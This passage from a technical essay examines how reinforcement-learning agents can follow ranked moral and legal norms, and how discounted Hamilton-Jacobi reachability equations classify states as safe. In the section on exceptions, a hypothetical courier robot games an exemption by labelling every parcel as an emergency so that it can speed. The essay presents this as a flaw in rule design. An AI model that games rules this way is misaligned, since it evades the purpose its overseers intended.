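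These two obligations call for different techniques. The robot can obey the prohibition by never taking certain actions, but it can't learn how to rescue someone from a list of forbidden actions, so it has to learn the rescue as a task. It also needs a ranking of the two obligations for cases where they conflict. According to Dargasz, a robot that has learned to put rescue first is arguably justified in pushing one person off the bridge to save another. Many people would disagree. Making the ranking explicit lets them see exactly what they disagree with, but doesn't make it right.

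### When moral theories disagree

The designers may be unsure which moral theory is correct. Ecoffet and Lehman consider an agent that gives each theory a credence, the probability that the theory is right. The obvious method is to multiply each theory's reward by its credence and add the results, but this works only if the theories use a common scale.

Suppose we assign a credence of 0.6 to a utilitarian theory and 0.4 to a rule-based theory. Driving fast has a value of 2 under the utilitarian theory and −1 under the rule-based theory, while driving slowly has values of 1 and 0. Weighted by credence, driving fast scores 0.8 and driving slowly scores 0.6. If the −1 were −10, driving fast would score −2.8. Both versions of the rule-based theory rank the two actions the same way, and it's unclear what could make one version's units the right ones to compare with units of happiness.

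Ecoffet and Lehman therefore try voting. Nash voting gives each theory the same budget of votes to use over time and weights those votes by the theory's credence. One theory's votes on a trivial matter can then equal another's on a grave one, and a compromise that no theory ranks first can never win. Variance voting instead rescales the theories' preferences so that they vary equally, on average, over the states the agent meets. This gives a theory more influence when more than usual is at stake under it. But if the agent faced the same choice every day, the utilitarian theory above would always win over the rule-based one, however serious the offence was under the rule-based theory.

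Some flaws are unavoidable, because the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no deterministic voting system can meet a short list of reasonable conditions without making one voter a dictator. If the scales stay fixed, variance voting is equivalent to using one weighted reward. But the scales depend on which states the policy visits, and the policy depends on the scales, so the contraction theorem doesn't guarantee that the process converges. It did converge in Ecoffet and Lehman's experiments.

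Kolker and colleagues avoid a common scale by asking whether someone could reasonably regret a decision afterwards. Their test case is Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin. If he waits two hours for his next delivery, he dies with probability 0.84. If he steals insulin from his neighbour Carla, both live with probability 0.6, only Hal dies with probability 0.15, only Carla with probability 0.15, and both die with probability 0.1. If each death counts as −10, waiting has an expected value of −8.4 and stealing −5.

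In this method, an outcome is open to reproach if it violates a moral theory, another action could have avoided the violation, and the chosen action made it more likely. The agent picks the action that is least likely to end in reproach. If a rule against theft ranks equally with utility, every outcome of stealing the insulin is open to reproach, while waiting is open to reproach only if Hal dies. Hal should therefore wait, though he will probably die. If utility ranks above the rule, he should steal. The method doesn't need an exchange rate between theft and death, but someone still has to rank the theories.

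### How well do trained agents follow ranked norms?

MoralityGym, a benchmark that Rosen and colleagues published in 2026, contains 98 variations on the trolley problem, in which an agent can save several people by sacrificing fewer. In one of them, the agent can let a trolley kill five people, divert it so that it kills three, or push a bystander in front of it, which kills only the bystander. The designers rank the norms, for example putting "do not cause harm by pushing" above "minimise deaths".

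They turn this ranking into a score by giving the higher norm a weight of 200 and the lower one a weight of 1. A third norm ranked above both would have a weight of 20,200. The score is a weighted sum, so it can only approximate strict priority. Suppose an agent diverts the trolley but has a one-in-a-thousand chance of pushing the bystander by accident. It loses about 0.2 on the higher norm and gains about 0.4 on the lower one, so it scores better than an agent that does nothing. Strict priority would favour doing nothing, even though two more people would die. In this case the weighted sum seems to give a better result than strict priority.

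Rosen and colleagues trained agents in four ways and compared their scores with those of a random agent across 14 combinations of a scenario and a ranking of norms. The agent trained on the task reward minus a moral penalty, with the balance set by experts, had the highest score in all 14, ranging from 0.79 to 0.996. Of the two methods designed for constrained MDPs, constrained policy optimisation scored between 0.47 and 0.91. The other, which adjusts the penalty for a violation during training, scored below the random agent in 13 of the 14 cases.

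These results don't show that penalties are better than constraints in general. The penalty used the same weights as the score, so the winning agent was trained on nearly the same measure used to evaluate it. The constrained methods may have failed because they trained badly, not because a constraint is the wrong way to express a norm. Some high scores are also easy to get, since the random agent scored 0.955 in one scenario with a norm against pushing. Because the environment reports every violation to the agent, the benchmark tests whether agents follow norms that someone has already identified and ranked.

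### What the law leaves open

A judge often has to settle what a norm requires before anyone can tell whether an agent has broken it. In 1958 the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart discussed a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. The rule clearly applies to cars, but it is unclear whether it applies to bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. A modeller has to decide whether it applies to a delivery robot before removing "enter the park" from the robot's actions or leaving it in, and courts may never have considered that question.

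If the model treats the robot's legal status as one more uncertain fact, the prohibition again becomes a fine to be weighed against the gain. Suppose a shortcut through the park gains 1, the fine is 3, and the owner's lawyer puts the chance that a court would count the robot as a vehicle at 20%. The expected fine is 0.6, so the model-optimal policy takes the shortcut. Treating every doubtful action as forbidden avoids this problem, but the robot then gives up many things that the law allows.

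Rules also have exceptions, which can have exceptions of their own. Makarova and Abbas describe a home-care robot that should give an elderly person medication after breakfast, except on fasting days. In *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026), a learning agent has advisers that represent people such as its user, its manufacturer and the police. The advisers argue about whether a norm applies in the current situation. One argument can defeat a norm, and a later one can reinstate it. This process is closer to legal practice than a fixed list of forbidden actions is. Alcaraz cites the philosopher Chaïm Perelman's remark that people who disagree about a decision haven't necessarily made an error of logic or calculation, but may be arguing about which rule applies.

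Some legal standards cannot be checked at the moment of acting. A court decides afterwards whether a driver took reasonable care, based on what a careful person would have done. Other legal terms depend on facts that a model of the agent's environment may not include. The pricing programs discussed earlier never communicated, so whether they broke a law against price-fixing agreements would depend on what counts as an agreement.

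Exceptions also allow what Alcaraz calls norm avoidance, in which an agent obeys the letter of a norm by arranging for it not to apply. Suppose the speed limit exempts emergency deliveries, and the courier robot can label its own parcels. If labelling carries no penalty, the model-optimal policy is to mark every parcel as an emergency and always drive fast, which is worth 13.79 again. A judge could reject this as an abuse of the exemption even if the statute contains nothing about labels, because judges can consider what an exemption is for. That purpose will affect the robot's policy only if someone has written it into the model.

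## What does contraction contribute to methods that keep a system out of danger?

A policy can stay within a cost budget like the courier's and still cause accidents, because the budget limits harm only on average. Some engineering methods therefore drop the sum of rewards and determine whether the system can avoid failure forever. They still use a Bellman equation, but without a discount its operator is not a contraction. Adding a discount makes it one and also changes which states count as safe.

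### The worst moment instead of the total

Suppose a designer gives each state x a number ℓ(x) that is positive if the system has failed and zero or negative otherwise. For a robot beside a canal, ℓ could be −3 when the robot is three metres from the edge and +1 when it is in the water. The value of a state is the largest ℓ that the robot will ever encounter from there:

V(x) = least upper bound of ℓ(x₀), ℓ(x₁), ℓ(x₂), …, starting from x₀ = x.

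The robot will fail if V(x) is positive and will never fail otherwise. A robot two metres from the canal and driving too fast to stop has ℓ = −2 but V = 1.

This approach is called Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, after the type of differential equation that V satisfies in continuous time. Ganai, Gao and Herbert (2024), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning*, explain that it can find the states from which a system may be forced into failure whatever actions it takes. The controller chooses actions to minimize V, and in the full version an opponent chooses disturbances, such as gusts of wind, to maximize it, much as in a robust MDP.

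Traditional solvers compute V on a grid of states. According to Ganai and colleagues, engineers have used them only for systems with at most six dimensions. For a humanoid robot with 37 degrees of freedom, a grid with ten values for each would have 10³⁷ points, even if it left out the velocities. This is why researchers try to learn V instead, and why they want a contraction.

### Why the undiscounted operator is not a contraction

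The worst moment from now on is either the present one or a later one. If each action leads to one known next state, then

V(x) = max( ℓ(x), min over actions of V(next state) ).

The right-hand side defines an operator T. A minimum or maximum changes by no more than the largest change in its entries, so T never moves two guesses further apart, but it may not bring them closer. Suppose the robot parks for good at a spot where ℓ = −1. There, T V = max(−1, V), so every number greater than or equal to −1 is a fixed point. The true value is −1, but value iteration that starts from a guess of 1 stays at 1, which wrongly classifies the safely parked robot as doomed.

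In a small model, an easy remedy is to start from V₀ = ℓ. After k rounds, Vₖ is the lowest peak value of ℓ that the robot can achieve over the next k steps. The values of Vₖ can only rise from round to round, and in a finite model there are only finitely many values they can take. The iteration therefore reaches the true value, which is the smallest fixed point, after finitely many rounds and stops there.

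So an exact table with predictable transitions doesn't need a contraction, but learning does because learned estimates contain errors. Without a contraction, if one bad update raises the parked robot's value from −1 to 0.5, every later update computes max(−1, 0.5) and the value stays at 0.5.

### The discounted safety Bellman equation

Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, introduced a discounted version:

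V(x) = (1 − γ) ℓ(x) + γ max( ℓ(x), min over actions of V(next state) ).

Papers differ in their choice of sign. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Rao, Jayanth and colleagues, 2026) uses positive numbers for safe states, so its equation has a minimum where this one has a maximum, and its controller maximises.

The contraction proof is much like the one for rewards. For two guesses V and V′, the term (1 − γ)ℓ(x) cancels. Neither the minimum nor the maximum can enlarge the distance between the guesses, so multiplying by γ gives

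‖T V − T V′‖ ≤ γ ‖V − V′‖.

The operator also satisfies Blackwell's two conditions, monotonicity and discounting.

At γ = 0.9, repeated updates change a guess of 1 for the parked robot to 0.8, then 0.62, and the guess approaches the correct value of −1. Discounting therefore removes errors that the undiscounted operator would preserve.

### A certain failure that counts as safe

Now suppose the robot is rolling towards the canal and cannot stop. For n steps ℓ is −1, and from then on it is +1. Before the robot reaches the water, the maximum in the equation is always the next state's value, so

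Vₙ = −(1 − γ) + γVₙ₋₁, with V₀ = 1.

Adding 1 to both sides gives Vₙ + 1 = γ(Vₙ₋₁ + 1), and therefore

Vₙ = 2γⁿ − 1.

At γ = 0.9, this value is 0.06 six steps before the failure and −0.04 seven steps before it, so the equation classifies a robot as safe even though it is certain to be in the canal in seven steps. More rounds of value iteration would not change this, because −0.04 is the exact value at the fixed point. It is the expected worst ℓ if the run ended with probability 0.1 after each step. The robot would then reach the water with probability 0.48, giving an expected worst ℓ of 0.48 − 0.52 = −0.04.

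Discounting can make a dangerous state look safe, but never the reverse. Let V* be the true, undiscounted value. Since ℓ is never above V*, applying the discounted operator to V* gives (1 − γ)ℓ + γV*, which is at most V*. By monotonicity, applying the operator again never raises the result, so the discounted value is never above the true one.

It can also lead to the wrong action. Suppose one road at a fork puts the robot seven steps from certain failure in the canal, and the other is a narrow lane where ℓ stays at −0.02 forever. The controller chooses the road with the lower value, which at γ = 0.9 is the road to the canal.

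Discounting also makes the scale of ℓ matter. If being in the water counted as +9 instead of +1, the value would be 10γⁿ − 1, and the warning would come 21 steps before the failure instead of six. The sign of the undiscounted value doesn't depend on how large ℓ is after a failure.

The standard reply is that the original value returns as γ approaches one.

| γ | Value seven steps before failure | Earliest warning |
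|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −0.04 | 6 steps before |
| 0.95 | 0.40 | 13 steps before |
| 0.99 | 0.86 | 68 steps before |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 692 steps before |

In a finite model with predictable transitions, some γ below one gives every state the right sign. As with Blackwell optimality, nobody knows that threshold in advance. A common solution is to raise γ during training, so that a low γ quickly removes the errors of the first guess and a higher one then warns of failures further ahead. This is reasonable, but raising γ weakens the contraction as it improves the answer, and at γ = 1 the guarantee no longer holds. If training stops at 0.99, the robot in this example still gets no warning of a failure 69 steps away.

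A different question can turn the error into a cautious one. In a reach-avoid problem, the system has to reach a target without failing on the way. Let p(x) be zero or negative in the target and positive elsewhere. Ganai and colleagues give the discounted equation of Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2021), in *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, as

V = (1 − γ) max(p, ℓ) + γ max( ℓ, min(p, lowest next V) ),

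where a value of zero or less means that the system can succeed. Suppose the robot is n steps from a safe parking space, with ℓ = −1 throughout and p falling from 1 to −1 on arrival. Then V = 1 − 2γⁿ. At γ = 0.9 and seven steps this is +0.04, so the equation wrongly treats the space as out of reach. Here the discount makes the robot too cautious instead of too bold. If a safe resting place exists, it may therefore be better to require the robot to reach it than to require it to stay out of the canal forever.

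### An operator that keeps the sign

Another way to discount is to multiply only the future value:

V(x) = max( ℓ(x), γ × min over actions of V(next state) ).

The value is then the largest γᵏℓ(xₖ) along the path. Multiplying by γᵏ never changes a sign, so every state from which failure is certain has a positive value, however far away the failure is. Seven steps from the canal, the value is 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48.

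In *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*, El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026) develop this idea for continuous time. They assume that the dynamics are deterministic and do not change over time, that small changes in the state have limited effects, that the available controls form a closed and bounded set, and that ℓ is bounded. Under these assumptions, they prove that the operator is a contraction and that its fixed point is also the solution of the corresponding Hamilton-Jacobi equation. They write the theory for reaching a target and state that avoiding failure is analogous.

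When the horizon is infinite, keeping the sign makes safe states hard to distinguish from states where failure is certain but distant. Since ℓ is bounded and γᵏ shrinks to zero, every state from which the system can stay safe has a value of exactly 0. At γ = 0.9, a robot 70 steps from certain failure has a value of 0.0006. The signs are correct, but a tiny error is enough to confuse the two cases.

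Even exact value iteration can produce an estimate with the wrong sign after every round. For the parked robot, a starting guess of 1 becomes 0.9, then 0.81, and so on. These estimates converge to the correct value of 0, but they are all positive, so the robot never counts as safe. Starting from ℓ = −1 avoids this because the estimates then approach 0 from below. With a finite horizon, which El-Hajj and colleagues also cover, the parked robot's value stays strictly negative.

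The operator was tested with a neural network on two small systems. For the first, a point mass with limited acceleration, the learned values closely matched a reference solution. The point mass can reach its target from every state, so there was no boundary between success and failure to check. The second was a car that drives at constant speed and can only steer. The learned boundary of its unsafe region aligned well with the boundary from an undiscounted solver. The experimental evidence that the learned values have the right signs therefore comes only from the car, which has three state variables.

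### Looking further ahead

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *λ-Reachability*, separate the strength of the contraction from the accuracy of the answer. Their method evaluates a fixed policy. Each update looks ahead a random number of steps n, with probability (1 − λ)λⁿ⁻¹, and takes the largest ℓ along the way. With probability δⁿ, it also includes the current estimate of V at the end of that stretch, and otherwise it ignores the estimate. The contraction factor is the average of δⁿ, which is

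(1 − λ)δ / (1 − λδ).

With λ = δ = 0.99, the settings in their main experiments, the contraction factor is about 0.50, compared with 0.99 for Fisac's equation at γ = 0.99. The fixed point is also more accurate. In the canal example, it gives a warning up to 166 steps before the failure, compared with 68. Chen, Li and colleagues prove that the fixed point approaches the true value as λ approaches one, for any fixed δ below one. The contraction factor falls towards zero at the same time, so better accuracy no longer means slower convergence.

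The gain comes from using more data per update. At high λ, the update hardly depends on the old estimate because it relies on long records of what the policy did. The method doesn't choose actions. The theory also allows a look-ahead of any length, but the records in training are finite.

The experiments used a humanoid robot, first in simulation. The researchers pushed it or threw balls at it, and measured what fraction of the time before a failure remained when the warning came. On flat ground, the new method gave a warning with 99.98% of that time left. Fisac's one-step equation, with γ rising from 0.9 to 0.99 during training, gave a warning with 22% left. The new method classified 0.2% of doomed states as safe, compared with 49% for the one-step equation.

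Slow learning is a more likely cause of the one-step equation's poor results than the discount. Each one-step update passes information about a failure back by only one step, and training lasted only 2,000 steps. The researchers also ran their own method with λ = 0 and λ = 0.5. In the canal example, with δ = 0.99, the fixed points for these settings give almost the same warning, 68 and 69 steps ahead. In the experiment, however, λ = 0 achieved 26% and λ = 0.5 achieved 57%, because the method approached its fixed point faster with λ = 0.5.

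Results on the real robot were weaker. After pushes, the method gave a warning with 81% of the time left and classified 20% of doomed states as safe. With thrown balls, the figures were 74% and 31%. After pushes, λ = 0.5 gave slightly earlier warnings than 0.99, perhaps because noisy sensors make long predictions less reliable. In simulation, the labels relied on the assumption that a robot that was safe at the end of an episode would have stayed safe.

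### Combining safety with reward

A parked robot is safe but delivers nothing. Rao and colleagues therefore combine a safety value Y with a joint value Q for the task. In their convention a positive safety margin g means safe, and r is the reward. Leaving out the opponent's disturbances, their equation is

Q = (1 − γ) min(r, g) + γ min( r + expected best next Q, Y ).

The second minimum caps the joint value at the safety value, so a dangerous action cannot look good because of its reward.

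The operator for Q is a contraction with factor γ when Y is fixed, and so is the operator for Y when the policy is fixed. But both Y and the policy change during learning, because the policy comes from Q, Y measures the safety of that policy, and Q depends on Y. When two actions are nearly tied, a tiny change in Q can switch the policy from one to the other and change Y abruptly. Rao and colleagues state that their analysis doesn't guarantee a contraction for the combined update.

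They prove convergence by other means, updating Y much faster than Q. In a finite model, learning then converges to policies that stay safe and collect as much reward as any safe policy can. The proof assumes that the estimates stay bounded and that the safety values clearly rule out actions that could lead out of the safe region. It also assumes that learning ends up close to a set of value functions whose policies are already safe, whereas Banach's theorem works from any starting guess.

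Another condition is that the designer multiplies the safety margin by a factor of at least

(2 − γ)R / ((1 − γ)d),

where R is the largest reward and d is the smallest safety value among the safe policies. With R = 1, γ = 0.99 and d = 0.1, the factor is 1,010. Nobody knows d before solving the problem, and if d is zero no finite factor is enough for this theorem. Rao and colleagues advise making the factor as large as practically possible, but warn that large factors can cause numerical instability.

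They tested a neural version in 11 simulated environments with an opponent that disturbed the robot. Its average safety cost per run was never above 0.03, and in seven environments it rounded to zero. The neural version earned the highest reward in six of the 11 environments. In four of the other five, the method with the highest reward had a higher safety cost. In one hopping task, a separately trained safety filter, which overrides dangerous actions, had no violations but earned about a third as much reward as the neural version.

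These are good results, but they are not evidence that the system is safe at all times. Each average comes from 1,500 runs with five trained policies. Even if all the runs were independent and none had failed, they would rule out only failure rates above about 0.2%.

*Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (Jiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) takes a simpler approach to swerving on slippery roads. Its ℓ combines the distance to an obstacle with a measure of the car's stability. The method learns a discounted reachability value from recorded extreme driving and uses it as the cost in a constrained MDP. In simulation and with a real vehicle, it reached the goal more often than the alternatives and kept larger safety margins. However, the constraint applies only on average, like the courier's budget.

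### When a neural network approximates the value

None of these contraction proofs covers the neural networks in the experiments. El-Hajj and colleagues say that fitting a network after each update may destroy the contraction, as fitting did in the two-state example with w and 2w. They leave convergence as an open question. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that their strict safety guarantee no longer holds under approximation.

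Even if training settles and the network satisfies Fisac's equation to within 0.01 in every state, its error can be as large as 0.01/(1 − γ), which is 1 at γ = 0.99. The parked robot's value of −1 could then come out as 0, which is on the boundary. Training and testing cover only a sample of the states, so testing can't confirm that the equation holds to within 0.01 in all of them. A network with no error would still have the blind spot that the discount creates.

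A proof of safety doesn't require convergence. A policy can be proved safe with any function W that meets two conditions in every state where W ≤ 0: the system has not failed, and the policy's next state also has W ≤ 0. A system that starts with W ≤ 0 then stays in such states and never fails. The discounted value in the canal example does not meet the second condition at γ = 0.9, because it is −0.04 seven steps before the failure and 0.06 one step later. Value iteration can suggest a candidate for W, and checking these conditions reveals this kind of error, which remains after value iteration converges.

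The condition is hard to check at every state. Chen, Li and colleagues make this point about neural control barrier functions, which rely on a similar condition. Training usually enforces that condition only at sampled states, so guaranteeing that it holds at all of them requires separate verification.

Hsu and colleagues instead treat the learned policy as an "untrusted oracle" under a supervisory controller. For the robot by the canal, a supervisor could simulate each proposed action followed by full braking, and allow the action only if the simulated robot stops before the edge. A bad network would make the supervisor intervene more often but could not drive the robot into the water. Both the test on W and the supervisor's simulation use the model to predict the next state, so neither protects a robot whose brakes are weaker than in the model.
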